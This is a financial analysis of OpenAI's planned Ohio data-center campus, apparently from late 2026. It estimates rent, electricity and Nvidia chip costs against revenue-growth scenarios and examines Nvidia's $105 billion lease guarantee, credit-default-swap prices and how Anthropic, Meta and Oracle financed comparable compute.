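Financing practice suggests replacing the chips every five or six years. Nishball and colleagues report that the most common contract for renting out AI chips lasts five years, and that Nvidia typically guarantees AI clouds' revenue for six years. Lenders expect to be repaid within the term of such a contract. The chips may work for longer, but at a site with limited power, old chips use electricity that newer ones could put to better use.

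The same payment formula gives the yearly cost of the chips, this time over their shorter life. At 7 percent interest:

| Chips last | Low price ($282 billion) | High price ($376 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | $83 billion a year | $111 billion a year |
| 5 years | $69 billion a year | $92 billion a year |
| 6 years | $59 billion a year | $79 billion a year |

At the midpoint price and with a five-year life, the chips cost $80 billion a year, or $10 billion per IT-GW, which is about four times the rent. Even the cheapest chips in the table would cost more than twice as much per year as the highest rent above.

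The estimate uses current prices. A new generation of Nvidia hardware could cost more per gigawatt because it does more work, or less if competition reduces Nvidia's margins. Nvidia's revenue also doesn't include storage and other equipment that OpenAI would buy elsewhere.

Over 20 years, four generations of chips would cost about $1.3 trillion before interest, compared with $390 billion for the lease. But OpenAI can decide on each generation separately. In a bad year, it could keep its old chips, buy fewer new ones or wait for prices to fall.

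OpenAI has no such choice about the rent. If it could not afford new chips, it would still owe about $19 billion a year for the buildings, and it could not fill them with cheaper chips from AMD or Broadcom because Nvidia has exclusive rights. The lease is the smaller obligation, but it lasts much longer and is harder to reduce.

### From the first building to the last

OpenAI's costs will rise in stages as the buildings open. The table's figures for 2028, 2030 and 2032 are based on OpenAI and Nvidia's timetable, and those for 2029 and 2031 assume fairly steady construction. The table shows the annual rate of spending at the end of each year, in billions of dollars, using $2.4 billion of rent, $0.6 billion of electricity and $10 billion of chips per IT-GW.

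| End of | IT-GW open | Rent | Electricity | Chips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 2029 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 25.0 | 32.5 |
| 2030 | 4.25 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 42.5 | 55.3 |
| 2031 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 3.7 | 61.0 | 79.3 |
| 2032 | 8.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 80.0 | 104.0 |

OpenAI would pay less than this during each calendar year, because some buildings would open only partway through it.

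The figure for 2029 depends on the first gas plant, which its developer plans to start in stages from the third quarter of 2028. At the campus's usual ratio of generation to computing, 1.77 GW of gas supports about 1.4 IT-GW, and existing lines can supply another 0.8, for a total of 2.2 IT-GW. If SoftBank's affiliate never built the later plants and no other supply replaced them, the campus might grow no further, with a total bill of about $29 billion a year and rent of just over $5 billion.

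The table also assumes that someone else buys the chips and lets OpenAI pay over five years. If OpenAI bought them outright, it would need about $33 billion for the first 0.8 IT-GW in 2028 and $70 billion to $78 billion in each of the next four years. It would have to start replacing the first chips in 2033.

OpenAI does not have enough cash now to pay such sums, so it needs lenders for the chips, just as SB Energy does for the buildings. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee does not cover the chips. If OpenAI's lack of a credit rating raised the interest rate on the chip loans from 7 to 10 percent, the chips would cost $87 billion a year instead of $80 billion.

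### How the estimate compares with others

Buildings cost $20 billion per IT-GW and chips cost $41 billion, for a total of $61 billion. The campus needs 10 GW of generation for 8 IT-GW of computing, so this equals $49 billion per gigawatt of generation, close to the usual industry estimate of $50 billion or more.

Prices for rented chips offer a separate check on the yearly cost. Nvidia expects about 1.5 million of its chips in the first 4.25 IT-GW, which implies 2.8 million across the campus. If they ran all year, the yearly cost of $104 billion would be $4.20 per chip per hour. Nishball and colleagues put the current rental price of Nvidia's GB300 on a six-year contract at about $4.00 per hour, including the AI cloud's building, electricity and profit.

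OpenAI's cost in Ohio would therefore be close to the current market price, but the chips would be newer and should do more work per hour. At that price, the campus looks like a reasonable purchase for a company that can keep the chips in use.

Rental prices fall as chips age. Nishball and colleagues illustrate Nvidia's revenue guarantee to AI clouds with minimum prices that average $2.36 an hour over six years, which they consider the lower end of what Nvidia offers. If OpenAI had to rent out the whole campus at $2.36, it would take in about $58 billion a year, $46 billion less than its costs.

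OpenAI's 2030 targets leave only a thin margin over costs like these. Revenue of $350 billion and capacity of 30 GW work out at about $12 billion per gigawatt, compared with an estimated cost of $13 billion per IT-GW in Ohio. The 30 GW may include power for cooling, and some of it would open only late in the year, so this comparison makes OpenAI's position look somewhat worse than it is. If only 24 GW of the 30 reached the computers, revenue would be $14.6 billion per IT-GW. That would still leave little for staff, research and everything else, unless OpenAI's other sites were much cheaper to run.

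### Revenue growing at 10, 30 and 50 percent

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late 2026. If it grew 10 percent a year, it would reach $89 billion by the end of 2032. At 30 percent it would reach $241 billion, and at 50 percent $570 billion. The next table shows how much of that revenue would go to the campus's costs, including rent, electricity and chips.

| End of | 10 percent growth | 30 percent growth | 50 percent growth |
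| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 17 percent | 12 percent | 9 percent |
| 2029 | 49 percent | 30 percent | 19 percent |
| 2030 | 76 percent | 39 percent | 22 percent |
| 2031 | 99 percent | 43 percent | 21 percent |
| 2032 | 117 percent | 43 percent | 18 percent |

At 10 percent growth, OpenAI could not afford to use the campus, because by the end of 2032 the bill would exceed the company's entire revenue. It could still pay the rent, which would take 22 percent of revenue, but only by cutting other spending heavily.

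At 30 percent revenue growth, rent and electricity together would take a tenth of revenue at the end of 2032, which many companies could manage. The chips would take another third of revenue. At 50 percent growth, the campus would become steadily more affordable after 2030, because revenue would grow faster than SB Energy could open buildings.

All three rates are slower than OpenAI plans to grow. To go from $35 billion of revenue in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, it would have to grow 78 percent a year. The Ohio bill at the end of 2030 would then be about 16 percent of that year's revenue. OpenAI signed the leases expecting that kind of growth, so even the 50 percent case would be a disappointment.

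Slower growth is plausible, however, after the stall in October and November 2026. Companies also tend to grow more slowly as they get larger. Growing 50 percent a year would mean adding $25 billion of annualized revenue in 2027 but $190 billion in 2032.

### What remains for other suppliers

OpenAI has to pay its other suppliers too. If Bernstein's estimate of $184 billion for OpenAI's known agreements in 2031 excludes Ohio, the combined bill at the end of that year would be about $263 billion. Here is what each growth rate would leave, in billions of dollars:

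| Growth | Annualized revenue, end of 2031 | After other agreements | After Ohio as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 81 | −103 | −183 |
| 30 percent | 186 | 2 | −78 |
| 50 percent | 380 | 196 | 116 |

At 30 percent growth, the other agreements alone would use up nearly all of OpenAI's revenue. Adding the Ohio lease would leave a gap of $78 billion a year before salaries and other costs, about as much as the lower reported figure for Anthropic's stock market listing. Investors might fill that gap once, but OpenAI could not count on them to do so every year.

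To cover the whole $263 billion from revenue, OpenAI would need to grow its revenue 39 percent a year through 2031. If it also needed 30 percent of its revenue for other costs, revenue would have to grow about 50 percent a year.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because Bernstein's estimate could already include part of the Ohio bill. If the estimate included the whole bill, OpenAI's revenue would need to grow only 30 percent a year to cover its computing costs, or about 39 percent to leave 30 percent of revenue after paying them. The Ohio campus could also replace computing that OpenAI now rents. Its Oracle contract, which averages $60 billion a year, could end around mid-2032, and dropping it would free more than half the money needed for a full campus. But OpenAI would not have those savings in 2030 or 2031.

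### The assumptions that matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the 30 percent growth case, in which the campus costs 43 percent of revenue at the end of 2032.

| Assumption | Change | Campus's share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue growth | 10 percent to 50 percent a year | 117 percent to 18 percent |
| Construction | Two years late, with the same revenue | 23 percent |
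| Chip life | 4 years to 6 years | 50 percent to 39 percent |
| Chip price | High to low end of Nvidia's range | 48 percent to 38 percent |
| Rent | $25.6 billion to $10.8 billion a year | 46 percent to 40 percent |
| Electricity | 10 cents to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | 44 percent to 43 percent |

OpenAI's ability to pay depends far more on its revenue growth than on anything else. The rent, which OpenAI and SB Energy have kept secret, has little effect. If it were $5 billion a year higher than estimated here, the share of OpenAI's revenue spent on the campus would rise by only two percentage points.

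The table leaves out OpenAI's margin because it affects how much OpenAI can afford, not what the campus costs. OpenAI still spends more than it takes in, but suppose that by the end of 2032 it can spend 70 percent of its revenue on computing. With 30 percent growth, that would be $169 billion, leaving $65 billion for other suppliers after paying for Ohio. If it could spend only 50 percent, $17 billion would be left. The $48 billion difference is large, but raising growth from 30 to 50 percent would add $230 billion to the computing budget at the 70 percent share.

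A construction delay, which already seems likely, would shrink the bill but could also slow OpenAI's revenue growth. If the campus ran two years late, only 4.25 IT-GW would be open at the end of 2032, and OpenAI's costs there would be $55 billion instead of $104 billion. OpenAI is renting the campus because it expects to need the computing power. If a shortage of computing power reduced its revenue growth from 30 to 20 percent a year, the half-finished campus would take 37 percent of revenue, canceling most of the benefit of the lower costs.

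## How the landlord, Nvidia and investors treated OpenAI's credit

Before they signed, SB Energy and Nvidia had to judge whether OpenAI could pay for the Ohio campus, and they probably saw accounts that OpenAI has not published. Investors who lend to OpenAI's suppliers make a related judgment every day. All of them have other motives too, so backing OpenAI doesn't always show confidence that it can pay.

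### The landlord's condition

SB Energy agreed to sign each of the first nine leases "if and only if" Nvidia signed a guarantee for it, according to the contract that Nvidia (2026) filed in August. The wording by itself is weak evidence that SB Energy refused to rely on OpenAI alone. Lawyers routinely put such a sentence in a guarantee to show that the guarantor's promise was part of the bargain, which helps make the guarantee enforceable.

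If Nvidia does not use its option to guarantee the last 3.75 IT-GW of the campus, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). SB Energy would not have needed that condition if it had accepted Nvidia's guarantee merely because it was on offer. It evidently wants another company's credit behind all 17 leases, presumably unless OpenAI earns a strong rating of its own first.

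SB Energy also had strong reasons to be lenient. OpenAI is one of its shareholders, and its parent, SoftBank, is one of OpenAI's largest investors. The warrants that SB Energy gave OpenAI with the Milam County lease were worth $3.6 billion when issued, W.Media reports. SB Energy probably insisted on a guarantor with its lenders in mind, since a company that offers a tenant warrants worth billions to attract it is unlikely to be overly cautious about its credit.

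A lender to a 20-year project earns the same interest whether the tenant does well or spectacularly, so it cares mostly about bad years and looks for a long record of profits and an investment-grade rating. When OpenAI signed the leases, it had a great deal of cash and fast-growing sales, but it was losing money, no major agency had rated it, and ChatGPT was less than four years old. Nvidia sees the same problem at many AI labs, which it describes as "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support".

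Burke (2026) argues in *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* that banks know how to value land, building shells and grid connections over 30 years, but that the tenant is harder to assess. Burke works for Futurum, a research firm that also advises technology companies, including some involved here.

Several clauses in the guarantee suggest that SB Energy and Nvidia wrote it with lenders in mind. SB Energy may show it in confidence to bondholders and prospective lenders, and rating agencies may see it without signing a confidentiality agreement. On reasonable request, Nvidia must also sign an agreement with any lender that holds a mortgage on the building, setting out how its rights and the lender's relate to each other.

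### What SB Energy has borrowed so far

SB Energy does not appear to have borrowed anything for the Ohio site yet. Its November filing lists all 8.0 IT-GW as contracted but not under construction, and Quartr's summary of the filing mentions no loan for the site. The summary does mention a planned credit facility, but SB Energy intends to use the first money from it to repay about $473 million of older debt.

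This doesn't mean that lenders have refused. In August, people with knowledge of the plans told Rooprai and Bautzer that SB Energy would first settle how much equity it had, from its IPO and from SoftBank, and then raise debt through project loans and perhaps bonds. The IPO has been delayed, so the borrowing probably has been too.

The reason for the IPO's delay is unclear. In September, SB Energy planned to start meeting investors once the US Securities and Exchange Commission finished reviewing its filing, according to 황 (2026), in *SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼*, so a slow review could account for some of the delay. But by October, when The Information reported the possible delay, investors had also become much warier of AI companies with large debts.

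SB Energy's closest precedent is the $999 million of notes it sold in May 2026 to build its 50 MW data center in Austin. Milbank says the sale was SB Energy's largest project financing at the time and its first sale of high-yield notes, which are debt without an investment-grade rating. That is $20 billion per IT-GW, the same as SB Energy's average planned spending on its data centers.

At that rate, a single 472 MW building in Ohio would cost about $9.4 billion, more than nine times SB Energy's record in May. The nine buildings that Nvidia has agreed to guarantee would cost about $85 billion. SB Energy could not bear the cost of even one building for long on its own. At the end of September, it had $1.2 billion of debt coming due within a year, more than its unrestricted cash.

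There is no Ohio debt to rate, so no rating agency has had to decide how much Nvidia's guarantee makes up for OpenAI's lack of a credit rating. The interest rate on the first construction loan should be the best public measure of that.

### What Nvidia gets

Burke says Nvidia used the guarantee to buy exclusivity. OpenAI had spent the previous year arranging to use chips from AMD and Broadcom as well. Nvidia kept both companies out of OpenAI's largest planned campus by offering its credit. Burke notes that no other chipmaker has offered credit support on this scale, and concludes that OpenAI's choice of chips now depends partly on who can help it borrow.

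Accounts differ on how much of the campus the exclusivity covers. Burke thinks it covers all 8 IT-GW, while Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, describes Nvidia as the exclusive supplier for the initial phase. In the published contract, the exclusivity clause is part of each building's guarantee, so it might not apply to the last eight buildings if Nvidia let its option lapse. A rival chipmaker could then conceivably guarantee those leases in return for supplying the chips.

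Nvidia's other compensation is small by comparison. It prepaid $1.5 billion for SB Energy shares at a 10 percent discount, and the discount would be worth about $170 million at the IPO price. State of AI notes that Nvidia received warrants for its earlier, smaller guarantees but disclosed nothing similar for Ohio.

The guarantee's main attraction for Nvidia is repeated chip sales, expected to be $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation in the first nine buildings. Burke estimated the guarantee at $42 billion to $85 billion, which would make one generation of sales roughly two to five times Nvidia's exposure. The actual cap is $105 billion, so the ratio is about 1.4 to 1.9.

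If Nvidia keeps half of its revenue as profit, however, it would earn $75 billion to $100 billion on the first generation of chips, and a full $105 billion payout would exceed that. If OpenAI survived long enough to buy a second generation, Nvidia's total profit would be well above even a full payout, and its exposure would have started to fall by then.

Nvidia can therefore do well if OpenAI lasts five or six years after moving in, whereas SB Energy's lenders may depend on OpenAI's rent for up to 20 years. Nvidia's willingness to sign is thus weak evidence that OpenAI is a good long-term credit. A bank that earned only interest on the same promise would need much more confidence in OpenAI.

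The calculation also overstates Nvidia's benefit from the guarantee because it includes sales that Nvidia might have made anyway. OpenAI might have put Nvidia chips in another building, or Nvidia might have sold the same chips to someone else.

Nvidia protected itself in case OpenAI fails. It capped its liability, takes on the risk only as buildings open, and has OpenAI's promise to repay whatever it pays out. Under the contract, SB Energy also gives up any claim to equipment Nvidia owns at the site, and Nvidia may enter the building to repossess or sell that equipment.

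That clause would matter if Nvidia rented chips to OpenAI instead of selling them. State of AI cites a report that Nvidia held separate talks on as much as $350 billion of financing for the campus's chips. If Nvidia owned the chips, it could recover them after a default, but any money it put into them would be at risk on top of the $105 billion.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

The guarantee shrank by more than half in the three weeks or so between the first press reports and the signing. Hong and State of AI, both drawing largely on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, give this sequence:

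| Date in 2026 | News | Nvidia's shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late July | Nvidia is considering a guarantee of about $250 billion | Fell about 4.5 percent during the day |
| 10 August | Nvidia announces a program with six financial firms to fund AI infrastructure | Fell 2.9 percent |
| 14 August | The guarantee is now under $120 billion and covers only the first phase | No move reported |
| 17 August | The companies sign, with a cap of $105 billion | Near a record high, at about $225 |

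According to State of AI, Nvidia cut the guarantee after investors raised concerns about how much risk it was taking on. Much of the cut was a postponement, however, because Nvidia can still add the second phase later. If the earlier $250 billion figure covered the whole campus, it came to about $31 billion per IT-GW, compared with $24.7 billion in the signed deal. At the signed rate, a guarantee for all 8 IT-GW would be up to $198 billion. On that assumption, about $52 billion of the reduction came from better terms for Nvidia, and the other $93 billion from leaving out the second phase.

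The sum was large even after the cut. State of AI reports that Nvidia's guarantees of its partners' leases had previously been capped at $3.5 billion in total, with $712 million held in escrow against them. Six days before the Ohio announcement, a Morgan Stanley analyst still described Nvidia's direct credit exposure as mostly limited to "a couple of smaller neoclouds". State of AI attributes the calm response on 17 August to the earlier reports, which had made $105 billion look modest.

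The fall in Nvidia's share price in July suggests that shareholders took the risk of OpenAI defaulting seriously. If they had thought OpenAI almost certain to pay, they should have welcomed a larger guarantee, because it would have secured more chip sales at little cost. But share prices move for many reasons in a day, and Hong attributes the fall to a different worry, that Nvidia was using its own credit to create demand for its chips.

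### The dispute over circular financing

Jensen Huang says OpenAI will pay the rent. He compares the guarantee to Nvidia reserving memory and other components in advance when it can see that customers will want them. State of AI replies that the dispute has always been about whose credit makes the lease possible, and that nobody was confused about who would pay the rent.

The two sides are using the term "circular financing" differently. In the narrow sense, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer spends on the supplier's products. The Ohio guarantee doesn't do that, because OpenAI receives no cash from it. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February fits this definition better.

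In the broader sense, it means that the supplier's support creates sales that would not otherwise happen. The critics have the better case in this sense, because SB Energy would not have signed without a guarantor, and OpenAI would then have had no building in Pike County to fill with Nvidia's chips.

The comparison with components also has a weakness. If one customer cancels an order, Nvidia can use its reserved memory in chips for another, but the Ohio guarantee depends on a single customer unless another tenant is willing to move in.

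Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Rooprai and Bautzer that some circularity was inevitable with so few companies in the field, and that the real test was whether the investments earned decent returns. That seems right for the rent. Nvidia's support got the lease signed, but only OpenAI's customers or new investors can supply the cash for the rent. If enough customers pay, the circular financing will hardly matter.

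### Whether another tenant could take the site

Nvidia argues that the site could be relet to a cloud company or another AI lab. Many companies already use CUDA, the platform developers use to write software for Nvidia's chips, so a new tenant could take over the same machines with little trouble.

This argument is stronger for chips than for buildings, and Nvidia has guaranteed the buildings. If OpenAI defaulted, whoever financed its chips might remove them, and a new tenant would then have to buy its own as well as pay the rent. Nvidia could finance the new chips or leave its own equipment in place, but it would take on more risk to limit an existing loss.

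Chip rental prices from 2026 give mixed evidence on how strong demand is. In May, the hourly rent for an H200, one of Nvidia's older chips, fell roughly 40 percent in three weeks, from $7 to about $4, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia's Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. A drop like that after a default would greatly reduce what a new tenant could afford to pay. However, $4 is about what Nvidia's newer GB300 earns per hour on a six-year contract. The comparison is imperfect because short-term rents are usually higher than long-term ones, but an older chip renting for $4 an hour does not suggest a glut.

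The price of buying Nvidia servers was rising around the middle of the year. Liu's *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* attributes the increase to soaring demand for scarce memory chips and other components. Expensive components would raise server prices even if fewer people wanted the finished servers, so the increase only partly supports Nvidia's case. A growing stock of unsold servers would be a clearer warning of weak demand, but sellers rarely publish those figures.

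Demand from other AI labs is the strongest support for Nvidia's argument. Anthropic reports more revenue than OpenAI and has signed more than $440 billion of computing contracts that it can't cancel, and the main US markets have very little vacant data center space. Under those conditions, another company would probably lease a finished building in Ohio if one became available. However, Anthropic has already arranged much of its future capacity with Google and Amazon, which make their own chips.

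All of this evidence comes from a market in which OpenAI is one of the largest buyers, whereas the guarantee would matter in a market without OpenAI. OpenAI expects to be using about 12 GW of Nvidia equipment by 2030, about a third of it in the nine Ohio buildings. If OpenAI became insolvent then, Oracle, Microsoft and other suppliers could be looking for new customers for the other two-thirds while SB Energy was looking for new tenants. The other suppliers would have an advantage because they could offer working chips on short contracts, while SB Energy would be offering long leases on buildings that might be empty.

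The critics' argument that the landlord would be unable to relet the buildings when it most needed to is therefore strongest if OpenAI suddenly became insolvent. If OpenAI declined gradually, its rivals could take over the buildings one at a time.

CoreWeave's business is renting out Nvidia's chips, so the price of its debt is the closest thing to a market test of Nvidia's argument. Its bonds due in 2032 traded at 77 cents on the dollar in mid-October, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026). Investors would probably have paid more if they were confident that Nvidia capacity could always be rented out at a good price. But CoreWeave also loses money and owes nearly $50 billion, so it could fail even if it rented out all its chips.

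### What credit markets charge

A credit default swap is a form of insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so at 288 basis points, insuring $100 of debt costs $2.88 a year.

The premium gives a rough probability of default. If *s* is the yearly premium as a decimal and *R* is the share of the debt that lenders would recover, the implied yearly default rate is:

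h = s / (1 − R)

The implied chance of default within five years is then 1 − e^(−5h). The last column below assumes a recovery of 40 percent, as traders often do. The October price for SoftBank comes from Reuters, and the November prices come from *AI债务风险骤升* (李莹, 2026).

| Company | Date in 2026 | Yearly cost to insure $100 of debt | Implied chance of default within five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
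| Nvidia | 24 November | $1.43 | 11 percent |
| Oracle | 24 November | $3.56 | 26 percent |
| SoftBank | Mid-October | $4.24 | 30 percent |
| CoreWeave | 25 November | $15.34 | 72 percent |

These percentages are too high to use as forecasts. Sellers of insurance want to be paid for taking a risk as well as for their expected losses, so the implied chance of default is usually well above the real one, as 李莹 notes. Investors disagree about whether the prices are reasonable. A trader at Allspring, a US asset manager, said that AI debt had become better value but that its price had not yet settled. Robert Cohen of the bond investor DoubleLine thought it was already cheap enough to buy.

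None of these premiums is for OpenAI's own debt, but all four companies depend on OpenAI to some degree. Oracle is the most exposed, since OpenAI may account for about 45 percent of its contracted future revenue. Oracle's premium rose from $2.88 in mid-October to $3.56 on 24 November, four days after the company announced that it had all the money it needed to build OpenAI's capacity. Investors evidently still had doubts, some perhaps about Oracle's growing debt and others about whether OpenAI would pay.

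The cost of insuring Oracle's debt can't be converted, even roughly, into a probability that OpenAI will default. Oracle has other businesses and might survive OpenAI's failure, in which case OpenAI would be the riskier of the two. Oracle could also get into trouble even if OpenAI paid every bill. Reuters attributes the October increases to doubts about how soon AI investment will produce profits, and does not mention OpenAI. The cost of insuring US corporate debt in general was also rising in late November.

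SoftBank's borrowing costs matter more directly to the Ohio campus. People with knowledge of the plans expected SoftBank to supply some of SB Energy's equity, and higher borrowing costs would make that harder.

The five-year swaps also expire long before the leases do. A swap bought in November 2026 ends in November 2031, before the last Ohio building is due to open.

The swap prices are more useful for estimating what Nvidia's guarantee might be worth to OpenAI. Insuring $105 billion at Oracle's swap price would cost about $3.7 billion a year. At CoreWeave's, it would cost about $16 billion a year, more than the estimated $10.2 billion of yearly rent on the nine buildings. The comparison is loose, because the buildings should cover part of any loss and Nvidia's exposure will peak only around 2030. Even so, insurance at anything like these prices would have made the campus much more expensive.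 OpenAI instead gave up the freedom to choose its chips in exchange for the guarantee.

### Whether Nvidia could pay

Burke puts Nvidia's free cash flow at more than $100 billion a year, so the cap is roughly one year's worth. Nvidia would probably not have to pay it all at once, because it can delay its decision on each building for up to a year, and finding a tenant or buyer would take more time.

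Rating agencies still consider Nvidia a very safe borrower, but S&P has become less sure. On 25 November it placed Nvidia's AA rating on watch for a possible downgrade of one level within 90 days. S&P was concerned about how the company's board had handled Huang's departure as chief executive and quick return. 李莹's account of the decision does not mention the Ohio guarantee. A rating one level lower would still be far above the investment-grade minimum, so lenders to the Ohio project would have little reason to object.

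Nvidia's swap price has nonetheless risen to record levels, and it kept rising even after the company's shares jumped more than 30 percent on Huang's return. MarketWatch's *Why Nvidia's stock is dodging the AI credit scare* (2026) doubts that the price reflects much real credit risk, given how fast Nvidia's revenue and earnings have grown. Some buyers may be using the swaps to hedge against a fall in AI companies generally. Nick Ferres, who runs investments at the Singapore firm Vantage Point, believes instead that credit markets have been pricing in the big cloud companies' circular financing and off-balance-sheet commitments.

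The guarantee's main weakness for SB Energy's lenders is that Nvidia's income depends on the same industry as OpenAI's. A slump severe enough to bankrupt OpenAI would also cut Nvidia's chip sales, so Nvidia's cash flow could be well below $100 billion when the claims arrived. Nvidia would also have other claims to meet, since its guarantees to all its partners totaled $118 billion by November. Exercising the option on the rest of the Ohio campus would raise that total to about $211 billion, or up to two years of free cash flow at today's rate.

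## How other AI compute has been financed

Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is unusually large, but AI labs commonly borrow on someone else's credit. In mid-2026, lenders would finance AI chips only if an investment-grade company had promised to rent them or cover the payments, according to Nishball and colleagues, whose firm advises such lenders. AI labs rarely have such a rating, so they rely on the credit of their suppliers, cloud providers or investors.

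### Anthropic's chips and Anthropic's buildings

Anthropic has one guarantor for its chips and another for its data centers. News reports give a figure of about $35 billion for both arrangements, which makes them easy to confuse.

The chip financing closed in June 2026. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion to buy TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom's help, and rent them to Anthropic. A company set up for the purpose owns the chips, owes the debt and repays it mainly from Anthropic's rent. 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, relays Bloomberg's account of the terms:

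| Debt | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom cover a shortfall? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A1, sold to banks | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| Class A2, sold to insurers and other institutions | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | Yes |
| Class B | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | No |

An Apollo affiliate put in another $800 million as the owner, about 2 percent of the total. If Anthropic stops paying rent for a set period, the company that owns the chips sells them to repay its lenders. Broadcom then pays the class A lenders whatever they are still owed. If $20 billion of class A debt were outstanding and the chips sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would owe $8 billion, and the class B lenders would probably get nothing.

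Broadcom's support is close to Nvidia's promise in Ohio, but it covers chips instead of buildings. The loan rates give some idea of what such a promise is worth. The class B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the class A2 lenders, partly because they have no guarantee and partly because they rank lower for repayment. Broadcom's support on $30 billion of debt therefore saves at most about $825 million a year.

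OpenAI would have a harder time finding lenders for the roughly $329 billion of chips the Ohio campus needs than paying a higher interest rate. Only 13 percent of Anthropic's chip debt lacks a guarantee, and the whole deal pays for a little more than 1 gigawatt of computing, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). Equipping the Ohio campus would take more than nine deals of that size.

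Developers sold more than $15 billion of bonds in nine months to build five data centers for Anthropic in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026). The developers are small companies, several of which started out mining bitcoin. They rent the buildings to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company that supplies the computing power to Anthropic. If Fluidstack defaults or goes bankrupt, Google takes over its lease payments.

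Google has guaranteed Fluidstack, not Anthropic. But Fluidstack could hardly pay the rent for long if Anthropic stopped paying, so the guarantee also protects the bondholders against a default by Anthropic.

By July 2026, Google had guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, up from $6.5 billion in September 2025. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes this as Google's way of selling TPUs. Google also owns part of Anthropic, and its 2025 deals with two of the data centers' developers, TeraWulf and Cipher, gave it rights to buy their shares.

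Google's position is safer than Nvidia's in one respect, because it runs one of the largest cloud businesses and could probably fill an abandoned data center with its own work. Nvidia also has the right to move into the Ohio buildings, but it would struggle to use them itself. Its contracts to rent computing for its own research peak at $8 billion a year, according to its August quarterly report. Running the nine guaranteed buildings with new chips would cost about $55 billion a year, so Nvidia would need to find customers for nearly all of the space.

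### Meta's guarantee of its own campus

In 2025, Meta used a residual value guarantee for Hyperion, its largest data center project, in Louisiana. Meta has plenty of income and a strong credit rating, so its reasons were different from OpenAI's. It wanted to keep some of the debt for the campus off its balance sheet and have the option to leave.

Under a deal announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the joint venture that is building Hyperion, and Meta owns the rest. Bond investors supplied about $27 billion. Meta rents the campus for only four years at first, with options to extend. Lenders would not normally finance such an expensive campus on a four-year lease, so Meta promised to make a capped payment if it leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount.

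According to 董, the guarantee let the Hyperion bonds trade at about the same level as Meta's own debt. Morgan Stanley arranged both that deal and Anthropic's chip financing.

The two residual value guarantees have nearly opposite effects for the tenant. Meta's guarantee lets the company leave a long commitment at a limited cost. Nvidia's guarantee pays the landlord only if OpenAI breaks its 20-year commitment. OpenAI's own rights to leave are probably much narrower than Meta's.

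Meta's lenders also have a simpler risk to assess. If Meta left, it would pay them itself, and it would most likely be solvent at the time. Nvidia's guarantee matters most if OpenAI is insolvent, when Nvidia's own business might be shrinking.

### Oracle between OpenAI and its lenders

OpenAI has used another company's credit to obtain several gigawatts of computing capacity without a formal guarantee. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the data center buildings with investment from Blue Owl and loans from JPMorgan, and Oracle agreed to rent them for 15 years. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would also buy about $40 billion of Nvidia chips for the site. OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing service.

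Crusoe's lenders rely on Oracle's rent. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe that rent and have to pay for the chips. It could look for other customers, but nothing caps its loss or limits it to a shortfall. In return for this risk, Oracle keeps the difference between its costs and OpenAI's fees under their $300 billion contract.

Oracle has also taken on a risk that OpenAI has avoided. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract with Oracle lasts five years. If OpenAI declined to renew, Oracle would have at least ten years of rent left to pay on many buildings and would own chips that were five years old.

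In Ohio, OpenAI has taken that long-term risk itself, and presumably saves the margin that Oracle would have charged. It may not have had a choice. Oracle's borrowing costs were rising in 2026, partly because of its existing commitments, and another 8 IT-GW would have roughly tripled the capacity it was building for OpenAI. Nvidia had far more spare credit, but even Nvidia limited its promise to about half of the campus.

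### Nvidia and the AI clouds

Nvidia developed its financing methods with smaller customers. Before the Ohio deal, it had guaranteed $3.5 billion of leases for AI cloud companies. Its exposure on those leases falls over five to seven years as the companies pay their landlords. By November, its guarantees outside Ohio totaled about $13 billion.

Nvidia may provide more guarantees. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that the company planned "selective credit enhancement for nearly two gigawatts of compute" for another leading AI lab, which she did not name, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). At Ohio's rate per gigawatt, the guarantee could reach $49 billion. The November total is far too small to include one of that size, so by then Nvidia either had not signed it or had agreed to cover much less of the cost.

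Nvidia's promises to buy computing power from AI clouds are larger than its lease guarantees to them. It has agreed to rent up to $36 billion of computing power if the clouds cannot find better-paying customers. Most of this commitment covers fiscal years 2028 to 2031, at $6 billion to $8 billion a year, with another $9 billion after that.

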